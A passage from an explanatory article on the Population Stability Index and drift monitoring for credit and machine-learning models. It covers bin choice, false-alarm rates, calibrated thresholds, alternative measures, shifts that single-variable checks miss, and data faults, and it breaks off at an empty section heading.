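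### Bins and empty bins

The number of bins changes both the noise and the signal in PSI. With 100 cases in each sample and no drift, PSI averages 0.08 for five bins, 0.18 for ten and 0.38 for twenty. Going from ten bins to twenty can therefore move an unchanged variable from the middle band into the top one. *Measures of Population Stability* (2023) also objects that the number of bins can change PSI substantially.

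Coarser bins can also hide drift. Du Pisanie and Visagie imagine ten bins that each held 10% of the data and now alternate between 5% and 15%. PSI is 0.275, which is high enough to call for action. If the analyst merges neighbouring bins to make five, each holds 20%, as before, and PSI is zero. The merger loses nothing important if the model treats both halves of each merged bin alike.

Small bins cause trouble of their own. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how one such bin can dominate the total and trigger false alarms. An empty bin makes PSI infinite, so the software has to depart from the formula:

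- It can skip the bin, as in the version that Potgieter and colleagues use.
- It can substitute a tiny share for zero. An exercise in Codefinity's *Population Stability Index (PSI)*, an online programming course, tells learners to use 0.000001.
- It can merge the bin with a neighbour, which avoids the infinity but changes the number of bins.

How an empty band is handled can affect the PSI more than the data do. When the lowest band of the 50-borrower portfolio emptied, skipping it gave a PSI of 0.05, while replacing its zero with 0.000001 gave 2.49, about ten times the action threshold.

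Even a rare category can set off an alarm this way. A category that makes up 2% of the reference population will be missing from about 13% of random batches of 100. Each time, the substitution adds nearly 0.20 to PSI, which is almost enough to cross the 0.2 threshold that some tools use, even without noise from the other bins.

### Many variables, every day

Lewis's example concerned one distribution of scores, but a modern dashboard may check dozens of variables every day, and each check can raise a false alarm. Ba notes that if the K variables are independent and each check has probability α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. At α = 5%, that is 51% for 14 variables and 72% for the 25 that DataRobot tracks by default. When variables are correlated, their false alarms tend to occur on the same days, so fewer days have an alarm, but the expected number of alarms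 is unchanged.

For the fixed bands, the false-alarm rate α depends on the sample size. With ten bins and 200 cases on each side, a single unchanged variable has a 0.3% chance of passing 0.25. With 25 independent variables, the chance that at least one passes is 7% a day, or about two days a month. Some variable would cross the 0.10 line practically every day. With 1,000 cases on each side, the formula implies that even the 0.10 line would produce no false alarms for centuries. Adding variables therefore produces many more false alarms only when samples are small.

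Daily checks aren't fully independent, since they usually share one reference sample. If that sample happens to contain too few young applicants, every later batch will seem to contain too many. A reference sample of 100 cases sorted into ten bins adds an average of 0.09 to PSI however large the daily batches are, so the same false alarm can recur day after day.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested how often daily monitoring raises false alarms, using a public income dataset with about 30,000 rows and 14 input variables. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data, so any drift alarm was false. The PSI check used ten bins meant to hold equal numbers of cases and a threshold of 0.2. Singh repeated the experiment five times for each batch size and averaged the results. The table compares these averages with predictions from the chi-square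 formula, which assume a very large reference sample, independent variables and an alarm whenever any of the 14 variables crosses the threshold.

| Batch size | Days with a false alarm, as reported | Days implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | less than 0.01 |

The reported and predicted counts agree at a batch size of 50, but at larger sizes Singh reports more alarm days than the formula predicts. Singh doesn't state how the results for 14 variables were combined into one daily alarm, but this can't explain the excess, because the prediction already uses the rule that gives the most alarms, counting a day whenever any variable crosses the threshold. The formula's inaccuracy in small samples isn't enough to explain it either. In the simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, samples of 100 borrowers passed 0.25 about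 three times as often as the formula implies. Tripling the chance for each variable here would give about 16 alarm days at a batch size of 100 and less than one at 150.

Small or empty bins are a more likely cause. The dataset includes categories that Singh converted to numbers, and software can't divide a variable into ten equal bins if most people share one value. Rare values may end up in bins of their own. Singh doesn't say how the code handled empty bins, so this is a guess. The results support the general warning about small batches, but the paper's advice that PSI becomes suitable above roughly 200 cases may reflect this dataset and code.

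The other methods in the experiment have the opposite problem. They include the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a variable, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two multivariate samples computed from the similarities of pairs of points. A single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but both methods averaged between 0 and 0.4 at every batch size. If the KS test had raised an alarm whenever any of 14 independent variables failed at that level, it should have given false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days.

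Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results are identical with and without the correction for every method at every batch size. The paper also gives the wrong corrected level, 0.007 instead of 0.0036 (0.05 divided by 14). In theory, the correction does lower false alarm rates, though it also misses more real drift, but this experiment provides no evidence of how much.

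## Does a better-calibrated threshold solve the problem?

Statisticians have tried to repair the fixed bands by adjusting the threshold to the sample size, putting confidence intervals around PSI, testing against a stated tolerance, and replacing PSI with other measures. Most of these repairs make drift easier to measure correctly, but none uses the model's errors on current cases, so they can't show directly whether a shift does harm.

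### Critical values that depend on sample size

The simplest repair is to replace the fixed thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 with critical values from the chi-square distribution. These values fall as both samples grow, but if the reference sample is small, the test stays insensitive no matter how much new data arrives. With ten bins, a 5% false alarm rate and 100 reference cases, the threshold is still 0.186 when the current sample has 1,000 cases.

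The threshold calculation has to match how the team collects its data. The error rate of about 32% that Ba found arises because treating one of two equal samples as exact halves the critical value. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, describes a worse case. Its drift measure compares the average of 500 validation samples with the average of the latest 100 production samples. A team might set the threshold by splitting the 500 into halves and recording how far apart the halves tend to be. The noise in that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, but the noise in the production comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. An alarm meant to go off 5% of the time on an unchanged agent then goes off about 90% of the time. The paper's remedy is to simulate the comparison with the production sample sizes.

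A test with a correct critical value still detects only that a distribution has changed. In one of Ba's worked examples, a banking chatbot sorts 5,000 messages a week into five categories, and the share of balance enquiries rises from 25% to 33% in a week. PSI is 0.036, which counts as stable under the fixed bands. The chi-square statistic is about 90, far above its critical value of 9.5. Ba concludes that the fixed bands are misleading and advises the team to refit the balance category. But the example includes no evidence that the chatbot misreads more messages than before. If balance enquiries are the easiest kind to recognise, its error rate has probably fallen.

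Ba also covers power, the chance that a test detects a change of a given size. Ba advises against reading anything into the absence of an alarm if the power to detect the smallest change that matters is below 80%, and gives a formula for the number of current cases required. With the chatbot's reference sample of 5,000, the formula gives about 2,400 messages a week for a 90% chance of detecting a shift with a PSI of roughly 0.03. However, the formula is for a different statistic, which Ba says is not a valid test of whether any drift occurred. By the standard power calculation for a chi-square test, about 570 messages would be enough. The chi-square test would also need at least about 510 reference messages to reach 90% power for this shift, however many new messages arrived.

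For dashboards with many variables, Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level α. Each variable has a p-value, the chance of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/K, and flags the first k variables. In Ba's example with 50 groups of prompts, it flags six. Ba writes that the Bonferroni correction would flag only one, but five of the listed p-values are below its limit of 0.001, so Benjamini-Hochberg flags only one more group than Bonferroni.

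The procedure limits only false alarms about drift, so an alarm on a variable that really shifted counts as correct even if the model performs as well as before. The limit also applies to only one round of checks at a time. Ba notes that a weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and leaves methods for repeated testing to future work.

### Confidence intervals around PSI

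Burakov and Sudjianto propose reporting PSI with a margin of error. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of cases in bin i in the two samples, their standard error is

SE = √[ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² (1/aᵢ + 1/bᵢ) ]

and the 95% interval is PSI ± 1.96 × SE. They tried this on loan applications from the lender Home Credit, comparing the number of credit enquiries each week with a ten-week reference period. PSI jumped in April 2020, when lockdown cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, and the interval was very wide. From May onwards PSI stayed moderately high, with an interval clear of zero. Burakov and Sudjianto treat the April spike as noise and the later rise as real drift, and they advise teams to check whether the interval clears zero before acting on an alert.

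That check doesn't work as a test, because PSI can't be negative and chance always pushes it above zero. When nothing has changed, the formula gives a standard error of about √[PSI × (1/n + 1/m)], so the interval excludes zero whenever PSI exceeds 3.84 × (1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and no drift, PSI averages 9 × (1/n + 1/m), and the interval would exclude zero in about 92% of comparisons between unchanged populations. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, the longer paper behind the proposal, presents the check as a test with controlled error rates, but in this form it doesn't control them.

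The problem is worst in weeks with few applications. With 82 applications and a much larger reference sample, the interval would exclude zero at any PSI above about 0.05, even though chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.11 with ten bins. Ba warns that intervals of this type fail when there is no drift, and recommends using a chi-square test to detect drift and an interval only to estimate its size.

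A wide interval doesn't show that April was normal either. People who apply for loans during a lockdown may well differ from the usual applicants, and 82 applications are too few to tell. The rise from May is more convincing mainly because it lasted. Intervals are useful because they show when a PSI is imprecise, which a fixed threshold doesn't.

### Testing against a tolerance

Potgieter and colleagues wanted a test that ignores shifts too small to matter. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is

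PRS = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

For small shifts this is almost the same number as PSI, and it stays finite when a band has no current borrowers. The main novelty is in the thresholds. A bank first chooses δ, the largest change in any band's share that it is willing to accept. The red line, above which it rebuilds the model, is the value that PRS would exceed only 5% of the time if every band had moved by δ. The line between green and amber is set so that if every band had moved by 2δ, the portfolio would have only a 10% chance of staying green. (Banks can choose other percentages and multiples. These are the ones in the paper's bank examples.)

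A bank could set a tolerance of this kind based on the change in defaults it can absorb. If no band's share changes by more than δ and each band keeps its own default rate, the portfolio's average default rate can change by at most δ times the sum of the bands' default rates.

But Potgieter and colleagues recommend a δ that depends on the sample size:

δ = c × √[q(1 − q)/n]

where q is the share of the band that gives the smallest result, and c is 0.7 in the bank examples. The square root is the standard error of a band's share, so the tolerance is a fraction of the sampling noise. With ten equal bands, δ is 0.94 percentage points for 500 borrowers, 0.47 for 2,000 and 0.02 for a million. They tie δ to the noise partly because their approximation assumes shifts that shrink as the sample grows.

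Potgieter and colleagues criticise traditional tests for flagging negligible shifts in large samples, but their recommended δ brings the problem back. With ten equal bands, the sample size cancels out, and the portfolio turns red whenever n × PRS exceeds about 24.4. This is an ordinary chi-square test for any change at all, with a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. With a million borrowers, the portfolio would usually turn red if the bands alternated between 9.94% and 10.06% instead of holding 10% each.

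The table shows this pattern in the verdicts on their bank data. "Share moved" is the smallest share of borrowers who would have to change bands to turn the expected distribution into the observed one. The calibrated PSI column uses critical values at the 10% level for amber and the 1% level for red.

| Borrowers | Bands | Share moved | PSI | Fixed bands | Calibrated PSI | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
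| 50 | 5 | 18% | 0.310 | red | green | amber |
| 500 | 10 | 11.2% | 0.060 | green | amber | red |
| 2,000 | 10 | 6% | 0.020 | green | amber | red |
| 10,000 (portfolio A) | 20 | 10.6% | 0.106 | amber | red | red |
| 10,000 (portfolio B) | 20 | 2.8% | 0.0045 | green | green | red |

In portfolio A, from the previous section, two bands lost about two-thirds of their expected borrowers. Calibrated PSI and the PRS correctly flag this change as more than noise. In portfolio B, the largest change in any band is 72 borrowers out of an expected 500, yet the PRS still signals a rebuild. The portfolio of 50, where 18% of borrowers moved, gets only amber. A bank that cared about the size of the change would want something closer to the reverse of these last two ratings.

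Calibrated PSI and the PRS disagree about portfolio B largely because calibrated PSI assumes that the expected shares come from a sample as small as the current one, while the PRS assumes that they are exact. If PSI is tested with exact expected shares, it also turns red for portfolio B. So the PRS isn't necessarily the more sensitive statistic, even though Potgieter and colleagues found that it signals a discrepancy more often than calibrated PSI.

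Small portfolios instead produce too many false alarms. With 50 borrowers and five bands, the chi-square formula implies that about 45% of unchanged portfolios would be amber or red, because the amber line is set to catch most shifts of 2δ. Amber means only closer monitoring, but a bank with many small portfolios would closely monitor almost half of them even if none had changed.

One solution is to fix δ in advance. For the portfolios of 10,000, a tolerance of one percentage point per band would set the red threshold at a PRS of about 0.049. Portfolio A, at 0.077, would stay red, and portfolio B would turn green. But the amber threshold would then be about 0.15, above the red one. The three-colour scheme works only when the tolerance is small compared with the noise, so a bank with a fixed tolerance would have to define amber differently.

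### Other measures of a shift

du Pisanie and colleagues suggest two measures that don't depend on significance at all. The overlapping statistic adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band:

overlap = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The measure is 0.894 for portfolio A, meaning that 10.6% of borrowers moved. A manager can understand that without knowing any statistics, and the measure still works when a band is empty. But it also picks up sampling noise. In an unchanged portfolio of 50 borrowers and five bands, about 11% would appear to have moved on average, as much as really moved in portfolio A.

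Du Pisanie and colleagues' second measure is an effect size. It divides each band's change by √[qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] and averages the results, giving larger bands more weight. They recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. With B equal bands, the formula reduces to twice the share moved divided by √(B − 1), so reaching 0.1 takes a shift of 5% of borrowers with two bands but 22% with twenty. Portfolio A scores 0.049 and passes. The threshold isn't firmly established either, since the researchers use 0.05 in one of their simulations, where 0.1 would have missed several of the changes.

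They also test a method that two of them proposed earlier, which compares the largest relative change in any band with a tolerance that the bank chooses. With their example tolerance of 20%, it gives sensible results for the two large portfolios, where the largest change is 70% in portfolio A and 14% in portfolio B. But the method makes no allowance for noise in small bands. In one simulation it flagged income, whose distribution hadn't changed, because a band with about 3% of customers happened to grow by 24%.

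For data with sparse categories, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so one empty bin can't make it infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework* notes that it is also less sensitive to shifts.

In simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues, the size of a shift was only loosely related to credit risk. In one, the share of customers with no credit card from another provider fell from 50% to 30%, while the number of credit enquiries moved in a direction that lowered risk. PSI for the card variable was 0.20, but the average default rate only fell from 9.92% to 9.69%. In another, six variables shifted by about 5 percentage points each, four of them towards riskier groups. None of the six had a PSI above 0.03, yet the default rate rose to 10.67%. A higher default rate doesn't mean the model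 got worse, since a good scorecard would predict the rise. du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge that none of the measures they tested shows how a shift affects the model's overall outcome.

Taplin and Hunt (2019), in *The Population Accuracy Index*, bring the model into the calculation. Their index measures how uncertain the model's estimates are for current customers, compared with the customers it was built on. For a linear regression with one input it is

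PAI = ½ × [1 + (average of (y − x̄)²) / (average of (x − x̄)²)]

where x stands for the old values of the input, x̄ for their average, and y for the current values. A fitted line is least certain far from the centre of its data, so the index rises when customers move towards the extremes. They consider values below 1.1 acceptable and values above 1.5 a significant deterioration.

Two of their examples have the same PSI of 0.25. In the first, the input's spread grows to 1.6 times its old value, and the accuracy index is 1.78. In the second, the spread shrinks to about two-thirds of its old value, and the accuracy index is 0.73, which means the estimates are more precise than before. The second pattern is common after a lender introduces a better scorecard and stops accepting its most extreme applicants. The accuracy index distinguishes the two cases, while PSI would raise an alarm about an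 improvement.

du Pisanie and colleagues object that the index can miss a complete change of population. If the old values are −2, 1 and 1 and the new ones are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the two sets have no value in common, yet the index is a reassuring 0.86. The example is less damaging than it looks, because all three new values are close to an old one and a straight line fitted to the old data would barely have to extend. A more practical objection is that logistic regression, the usual scorecard model, has no simple formula for the index, so a bank would have to estimate it by simulation.

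A larger limitation is that the index measures precision and assumes the model's form is correct. If borrowers of every type become twice as likely to default, the index doesn't change. Because the index is a ratio, it can double even when the uncertainty in the estimates was negligible to begin with, as it often is for a simple model built on a large sample. For a variable split into categories that were equally common in the original data, the index is exactly 1 whatever the current shares are, so it would be 1 for every portfolio in the table above.

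### From the size of a shift to a change in loss

With a suitable test and enough data, a team can tell whether a variable moved by more than a given amount, and know how often the test will be wrong. To judge whether the move is harmful, the team also needs the model's error rates. Suppose the model used for portfolio A errs on 1% of cases in its best band and 15% in its worst. If the error rate within each band stays the same, a shift of 10.6% of borrowers can add at most 0.106 × 0.14 = 0.015 to expected loss. If the bank tolerates an increase of 0.02, the shift is harmless, even though calibrated PSI and the PRS both rate it red.

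Whether the error rates have stayed the same matters more than the choice of statistic. None of these tests can check this, because a recession can raise default rates within every band without changing any band's share. The bank needs outcomes, or a way to estimate them, to find out.

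## Which harmful shifts can single-variable monitoring not see?

PSI on one input depends only on how often each value of that input occurs. It does not measure changes in the correct answers, in which input values occur together, or in how much harm a mistake does. Any of these changes can raise a model's expected loss while every input's PSI stays in the "stable" band. Three invented cases show this, and a fourth shows the opposite error, in which a harmless shift raises an alarm. All four assume samples large enough to make random variation negligible.

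### Answers that change while the inputs stay the same

A clinic uses a model that sends patients under 60 home if they have a fever but no trouble breathing. With the current strain of a virus, 4% of those patients later need hospital care, but with a new strain, 20% do. The mix of ages and symptoms among arriving patients stays the same, so PSI is zero for every input, but the model's error rate on this group is five times as high. This is concept shift, and PSI would stay at zero however high the error rate rose.

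In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran PSI and similar single-variable measures on 20 artificial data streams from five families. The streams keep the distribution of the inputs fixed and change only how the answers depend on them. PSI detected nothing in four of the five families. It detected the change in the fifth only because the program that generates the streams also rescales the answers when the relation changes.

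Tests that compare several columns at once, including MMD, detected the change in all five families, but Pullu and colleagues had included the correct answers among the columns. No test could have detected the change from the inputs alone, because their joint distribution never changed. Pullu and colleagues also suggest adding the model's predictions to the comparison when available. Predictions can't reveal pure concept shift either, because an unchanged model's predictions keep the same distribution when its inputs do.

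Even when monitoring includes the labels, a small concept shift can go unnoticed. Pullu and colleagues used a 137.5-million-row table that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They left the inputs unchanged and altered a label they had constructed for the experiment. When 5% to 10% of the labels changed, their best test, a fast version of MMD, raised an alarm in 80% of the affected segments and 3% of the unaffected ones. When fewer than 0.6% changed, it missed every affected segment.

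### Inputs that change only in combination

An online shop sells in two countries, A and B, and uses a model to spot fraudulent orders. The model's inputs include the country that issued the customer's card and the country of delivery. The model errs on 2% of orders when these countries match and on 30% when they differ.

| Card from | Delivery to | Reference share | Current share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
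| A | A | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| A | B | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| B | A | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| B | B | 25% | 10% | 2% |

In both periods, half the cards come from A and half the deliveries go there, so PSI is zero for both inputs. But the share of orders where the countries differ rose from 50% to 80%, and the overall error rate from 16% to 24.4%. The answers for each combination are as reliable as before, so this is covariate shift, the kind of change input monitoring is supposed to catch. PSI on the four combinations of card and delivery country would be 0.42, far above the action line.

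The balance doesn't have to be exact. If the shares of cards and deliveries from A both rose from 50% to 54% while the mismatches rose to 80%, PSI would be only 0.006 for each input.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) give a similar example with continuous variables. They drew 50,000 pairs of independent, normally distributed values, then 50,000 more pairs with a correlation of 0.2. KS tests on the two variables gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so they missed the drift. The drift may not have been harmful, though, because in both samples the value to predict was the product of the two variables plus noise. A model that had learned that rule would remain about as accurate.

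Hinder and colleagues compared drift detectors on three kinds of artificial data stream, with 500 runs for each setting. In two of the three, only the relation between two variables changed. In those two, KS tests on each variable separately were hardly better than guessing at distinguishing drifting stretches from stable ones, while MMD and other methods that use the joint distribution did better as the change grew stronger. Hinder and colleagues advise relying on variable-by-variable checks only when changes confined to correlations are very unlikely or matter little.

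A team could compute PSI on pairs of inputs, as in the shop example, but a dashboard with 25 inputs has 300 pairs. With ten bins per input, each pair has 100 cells, and chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.20 when both samples contain 1,000 cases. Nearly every unchanged pair would be flagged for investigation. Checking pairs can also miss a shift. If three yes/no inputs start out independent and evenly split, and later only the four combinations with an even number of yeses occur, equally often, every pair of inputs keeps exactly its old distribution.

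### A rare group that grows

An insurer's model decides which car repair claims to pay without an inspection. Claims from one dishonest garage grow from 0.1% of the total to 1%. If the garage has a category of its own and all other claims form a second one, then

PSI = 0.009 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) − 0.009 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.02

This counts as stable under the fixed bands. PSI would pass 0.10 only if the garage's share reached about 3%, and 0.25 only if it reached about 6%.

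The amount of harm depends on how the insurer measures loss. If every mistake counts the same, the tenfold growth can add at most 0.9 percentage points to the error rate, even if the model is wrong about every claim from the garage and right about all the others. But if the model's decisions cost an average of $10 on an ordinary claim and $2,000 on one from the garage, the same growth raises expected loss from about $12 to $30 per claim, with a PSI of 0.02. If the garage's share keeps growing until PSI reaches 0.10, expected loss rises to about $70 per claim.

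The change goes undetected here more because of the fixed bands than because of single-variable monitoring. With 10,000 claims in each sample, the 5% critical value for two categories is a PSI of about 0.0008, so a test that allows for sample size would easily detect the change. The test would be much less reliable if the software put the garage into an "other" category with 10% of claims, because that category would grow only to 10.9%, giving a PSI of 0.0009, barely above the critical value. If only a combination of inputs identifies the group, such as new customers with old cars in one district, a change in that group may not show up in any single input.

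### A feature the model ignores

Mougan and colleagues describe a prediction target that depends on two inputs but not on a third. If a model gives the third input no weight, its predictions and errors stay the same however far that input moves, so the input's PSI could be infinite without any harm.

A shift in an input the model ignores is harmless only if that input is also irrelevant to the correct answer, given the inputs the model does use. A lender's model might leave out region even though people in one region default more often. If applications from that region increase, the model's error can rise. Fitted models also rarely give an irrelevant input a weight of exactly zero. A weight of 0.001 makes no difference until a change of units makes the input a thousand times larger.

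Identifiers are a common source of such alarms. In the Trendyol data, a KS test on each column raised an alarm in every segment, whether or not the labels had changed. Two identifier columns, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, differed between the reference and current samples because of how Pullu and colleagues selected the rows. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was about 0.20 for these columns and 0.06 for the label that had really changed. Harmless drift also occurs in working systems. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports statistically significant drift in the inputs of sales-forecasting models whose performance stayed stable.

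### How much harm a low PSI rules out

Under certain conditions, a low PSI does limit harm. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, and depends only on which bin of the monitored variable a case falls into. If the average loss in each bin stays the same, only the covariate term from the first section is left. Since losses differ by at most 1, that term can't exceed the share of cases that moved between bins:

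T = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates this share to the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) ≥ 2T²

The inequality holds in both directions, and PSI is the sum of the two divergences, so

PSI ≥ 4T², and therefore R₁ − R₀ ≤ T ≤ ½√PSI

*Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) gives the same limit in different notation. When the PSI of the full populations is 0.10, the error rate can rise by at most about 16 percentage points. At a PSI of 0.25, it can rise by at most 25 points.

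These limits are nearly as tight as possible. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (Sason, 2015) gives the smallest divergence for any given share moved, T. PSI is twice the divergence as Sason defines it, so its minimum is 2T ln[(1 + T)/(1 − T)]. The exact limits are therefore 15.7 percentage points at a PSI of 0.10 and 24.7 at 0.25.

Two bins are enough to reach the minimum PSI for a given change in bin shares. Suppose the first bin holds 57.5% of cases and the second 42.5%, and the shares then swap. PSI is 0.091, which is still "green". If the model is always right in the first bin and always wrong in the second, its error rate rises 15 points, from 42.5% to 57.5%. The upper limit given by the formula ½√PSI is about 15.1 points.

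Few teams would deploy a model that is always wrong in one bin. With error rates of 5% and 35%, the same swap raises the overall error from 17.75% to 22.25%. That is still more than twice a tolerance of 2 points. In general, the limit is ½√PSI times the gap between the highest and lowest error rates in any bin. A team that knows this gap, g, can work backwards from its tolerance ε to a threshold:

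PSI ≤ (2ε / g)²

| Gap between best and worst bin | Largest rise in error at PSI 0.10 | Largest rise in error at PSI 0.25 | PSI that guarantees a rise of no more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.64 |
| 10 points | 1.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.16 |
| 30 points | 4.7 points | 7.5 points | 0.018 |
| 100 points | 15.8 points | 25 points | 0.0016 |

Lewis's 0.10 threshold is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a model whose error rates differ little between bins. If the error rates differ by 30 points, the threshold would have to be 0.018, which is the average PSI that chance alone produces with ten bins and 1,000 cases in each sample. The limit is also a worst case, so a PSI above the threshold doesn't show that error has risen.

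Each of the three harmful cases breaks one of the conditions. The clinic's new virus strain changes the loss for patients in the same bin. In the online shop, the error rate among orders with cards from country A rises from 16% to 24.4% because more of those orders now go to country B. The insurer's loss can reach thousands of dollars, so a limit that assumes a maximum loss of 1 doesn't apply until the insurer multiplies that limit by the largest possible difference in cost.

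A model's score can shift a lot even when each of its inputs shifts only a little. Suppose 25 independent, normally distributed inputs each rise by 0.2 standard deviations. Each has a PSI of about 0.04, well within the stable band. If the model adds them up with equal weights, its score rises by one standard deviation. PSI on the score, which is what the index was originally used for, is then close to 1 and would give a clear alarm. Suppose also that the model errs on 5% of cases below the midpoint between the old and new average scores and on 35% of cases above it. Its error rate then rises from 14% to 26% while every input stays within the stable band.

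### Different error rates for the same inputs

Replacing single-variable checks with a perfect comparison of all the inputs would solve the online shop's problem but not the clinic's. Another invented clinic shows why. Its model diagnoses a disease whenever a test is positive. In the reference data, 20% of patients have the disease, the test is positive for 90% of them and for 10% of healthy patients, and the model's error rate is 10%. Positive results then rise from 26% of all tests to 50%. Without diagnoses from another source, the clinic can't tell which of these explanations is right:

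| Explanation | Share of positives who are ill | Share of negatives who are ill | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: each result means what it did before | 69% | 3% | 16.7% |
| Label shift: half of all patients now have the disease | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Faulty test kits: 40% of healthy patients now test positive | 36% | 4% | 34% |

All three explanations lead to the same unlabelled data, with half the tests positive and a PSI of 0.25. With a tolerance of 2 points, the shift counts as harmless if the disease has spread, but as harmful under the other two explanations, because the model has become worse by more than that.

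Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They consider a team that knows everything about the old data, including the answers, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. Without assumptions about the model, the team can determine the model's accuracy on the new data only if the team's assumptions about the shift allow just one possible relation between the new inputs and their answers.

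The proof uses two possible worlds with the same inputs, but for some inputs the chance that the correct answer is "yes" differs between the worlds. If a classifier answers "no" wherever "yes" is more likely to be correct in the first world than in the second, and "yes" wherever it is less likely, its error rate is strictly higher in the first world. The team has the same information in both worlds, so no calculation from that information can give the right error rate in both.

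This proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two worlds. If the team makes no assumptions about the shift, a simpler argument applies to any model. Every current prediction is right in one world and wrong in another. The inputs and the model's outputs are the same in both worlds, so anything the team computes from them, including confidence scores and embeddings, is also the same.

Garg and colleagues also show that assumptions can make the problem solvable. Under covariate shift, a team can reweight its old labelled cases to match the new mix of inputs, provided every kind of new input also occurred in the old data. Under label shift, it can reweight them by outcome instead. But the team has to know which assumption applies. In an example with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, the two assumptions give different error rates for every possible classifier. *Evaluating multiple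 models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) likewise describes methods for estimating performance without labels as relying on different assumptions. Some of those methods work well when their assumptions hold, but a team can't get those assumptions from a drift threshold.

### Faults in the data

Single-variable checks are much better suited to finding broken data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) points out that errors in the input data can cancel out a model's gains in speed and accuracy. A pipeline usually depends on each variable keeping its scale, values being present, and categories coming from a known list. Data that violate such assumptions can crash the system or lead to wrong predictions, according to the Amazon paper *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*.

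Changed units are easy to detect. If a lender's system starts sending annual income in cents instead of dollars, nearly every applicant lands in the highest of ten equal bins. PSI is then infinite, or about 12 if the software replaces the zero share in each empty bin with 0.000001. Eck and colleagues mention a similar risk in models that predict machine failures, where a sensor's output may change units.

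Missing fields are harder to detect, because software often fills them with a default value. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* recounts an outage at Google in which a failing data call set a feature to the error code −1. Suppose this happens to 5% of a lender's records, in a field that is otherwise never negative. If values below the old range have their own bin, PSI is about 0.54 with the same replacement for empty shares. But if the software puts −1 into the lowest of ten equal bins, PSI is only 0.02, and about one record in eight would have to fail before PSI reached 0.10.

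A simple rule can do better than PSI here. The data validation system described in ACM Queue keeps a list of each field's expected properties and prompts the user to decide what to do when a new category appears. A rule that income can't be negative would likewise catch the first −1, without comparing distributions or choosing bins.

Checking each variable separately works well for detecting faults, because they often affect one field at a time and shift it by a large amount. The alarm also identifies the field, so an engineer can find and repair the fault without waiting for labels. A check on the model's score may help less. As du Pisanie and colleagues note, two attributes can both become unstable but offset each other, leaving the average predicted default rate unchanged.

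Like the extra credit enquiry in the first section, a data fault changes what a recorded value means. The resulting shift in the inputs is a sign that the model is interpreting its cases incorrectly, but the size of PSI doesn't show how many predictions are wrong as a result.

Some faults don't change the distribution of any single variable. If a faulty database join attaches each applicant's income to somebody else's application, the overall distribution of incomes stays exactly the same, so PSI stays at zero. The same can happen if a data feed stops updating and keeps sending last month's values for the same customers. Engineers can catch the first fault by checking that customer numbers match across tables and the second by checking when each value last changed.

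## Do drift alarms coincide with falling performance in real data?

Invented cases can show that an input alarm may be wrong in either direction, but not how often it is wrong in practice. Measuring that requires a record of a real model over many periods, with the alarms and true outcomes for each one. The record must include periods when performance fell, to test whether the monitor catches a fall, and periods when it held steady, to count false alarms.

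Records of both drift alarms and performance in real data are rare. Researchers mostly test detectors on artificial shifts, and only once per shift, as Singh points out, whereas a monitor in production checks many variables repeatedly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives one reason: in real data, nobody usually knows when drift occurred, so alarms can't be scored against it. The paper therefore inserts drift into seven real data streams, for example by swapping class labels. This allows a fair comparison of detectors but can't show how often harmful changes occur naturally, or whether they resemble the inserted ones. Scoring alarms against harm is easier in this respect than scoring them against drift, because anyone with the labels can measure a fall in performance afterwards.

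### Alarms while performance held steady

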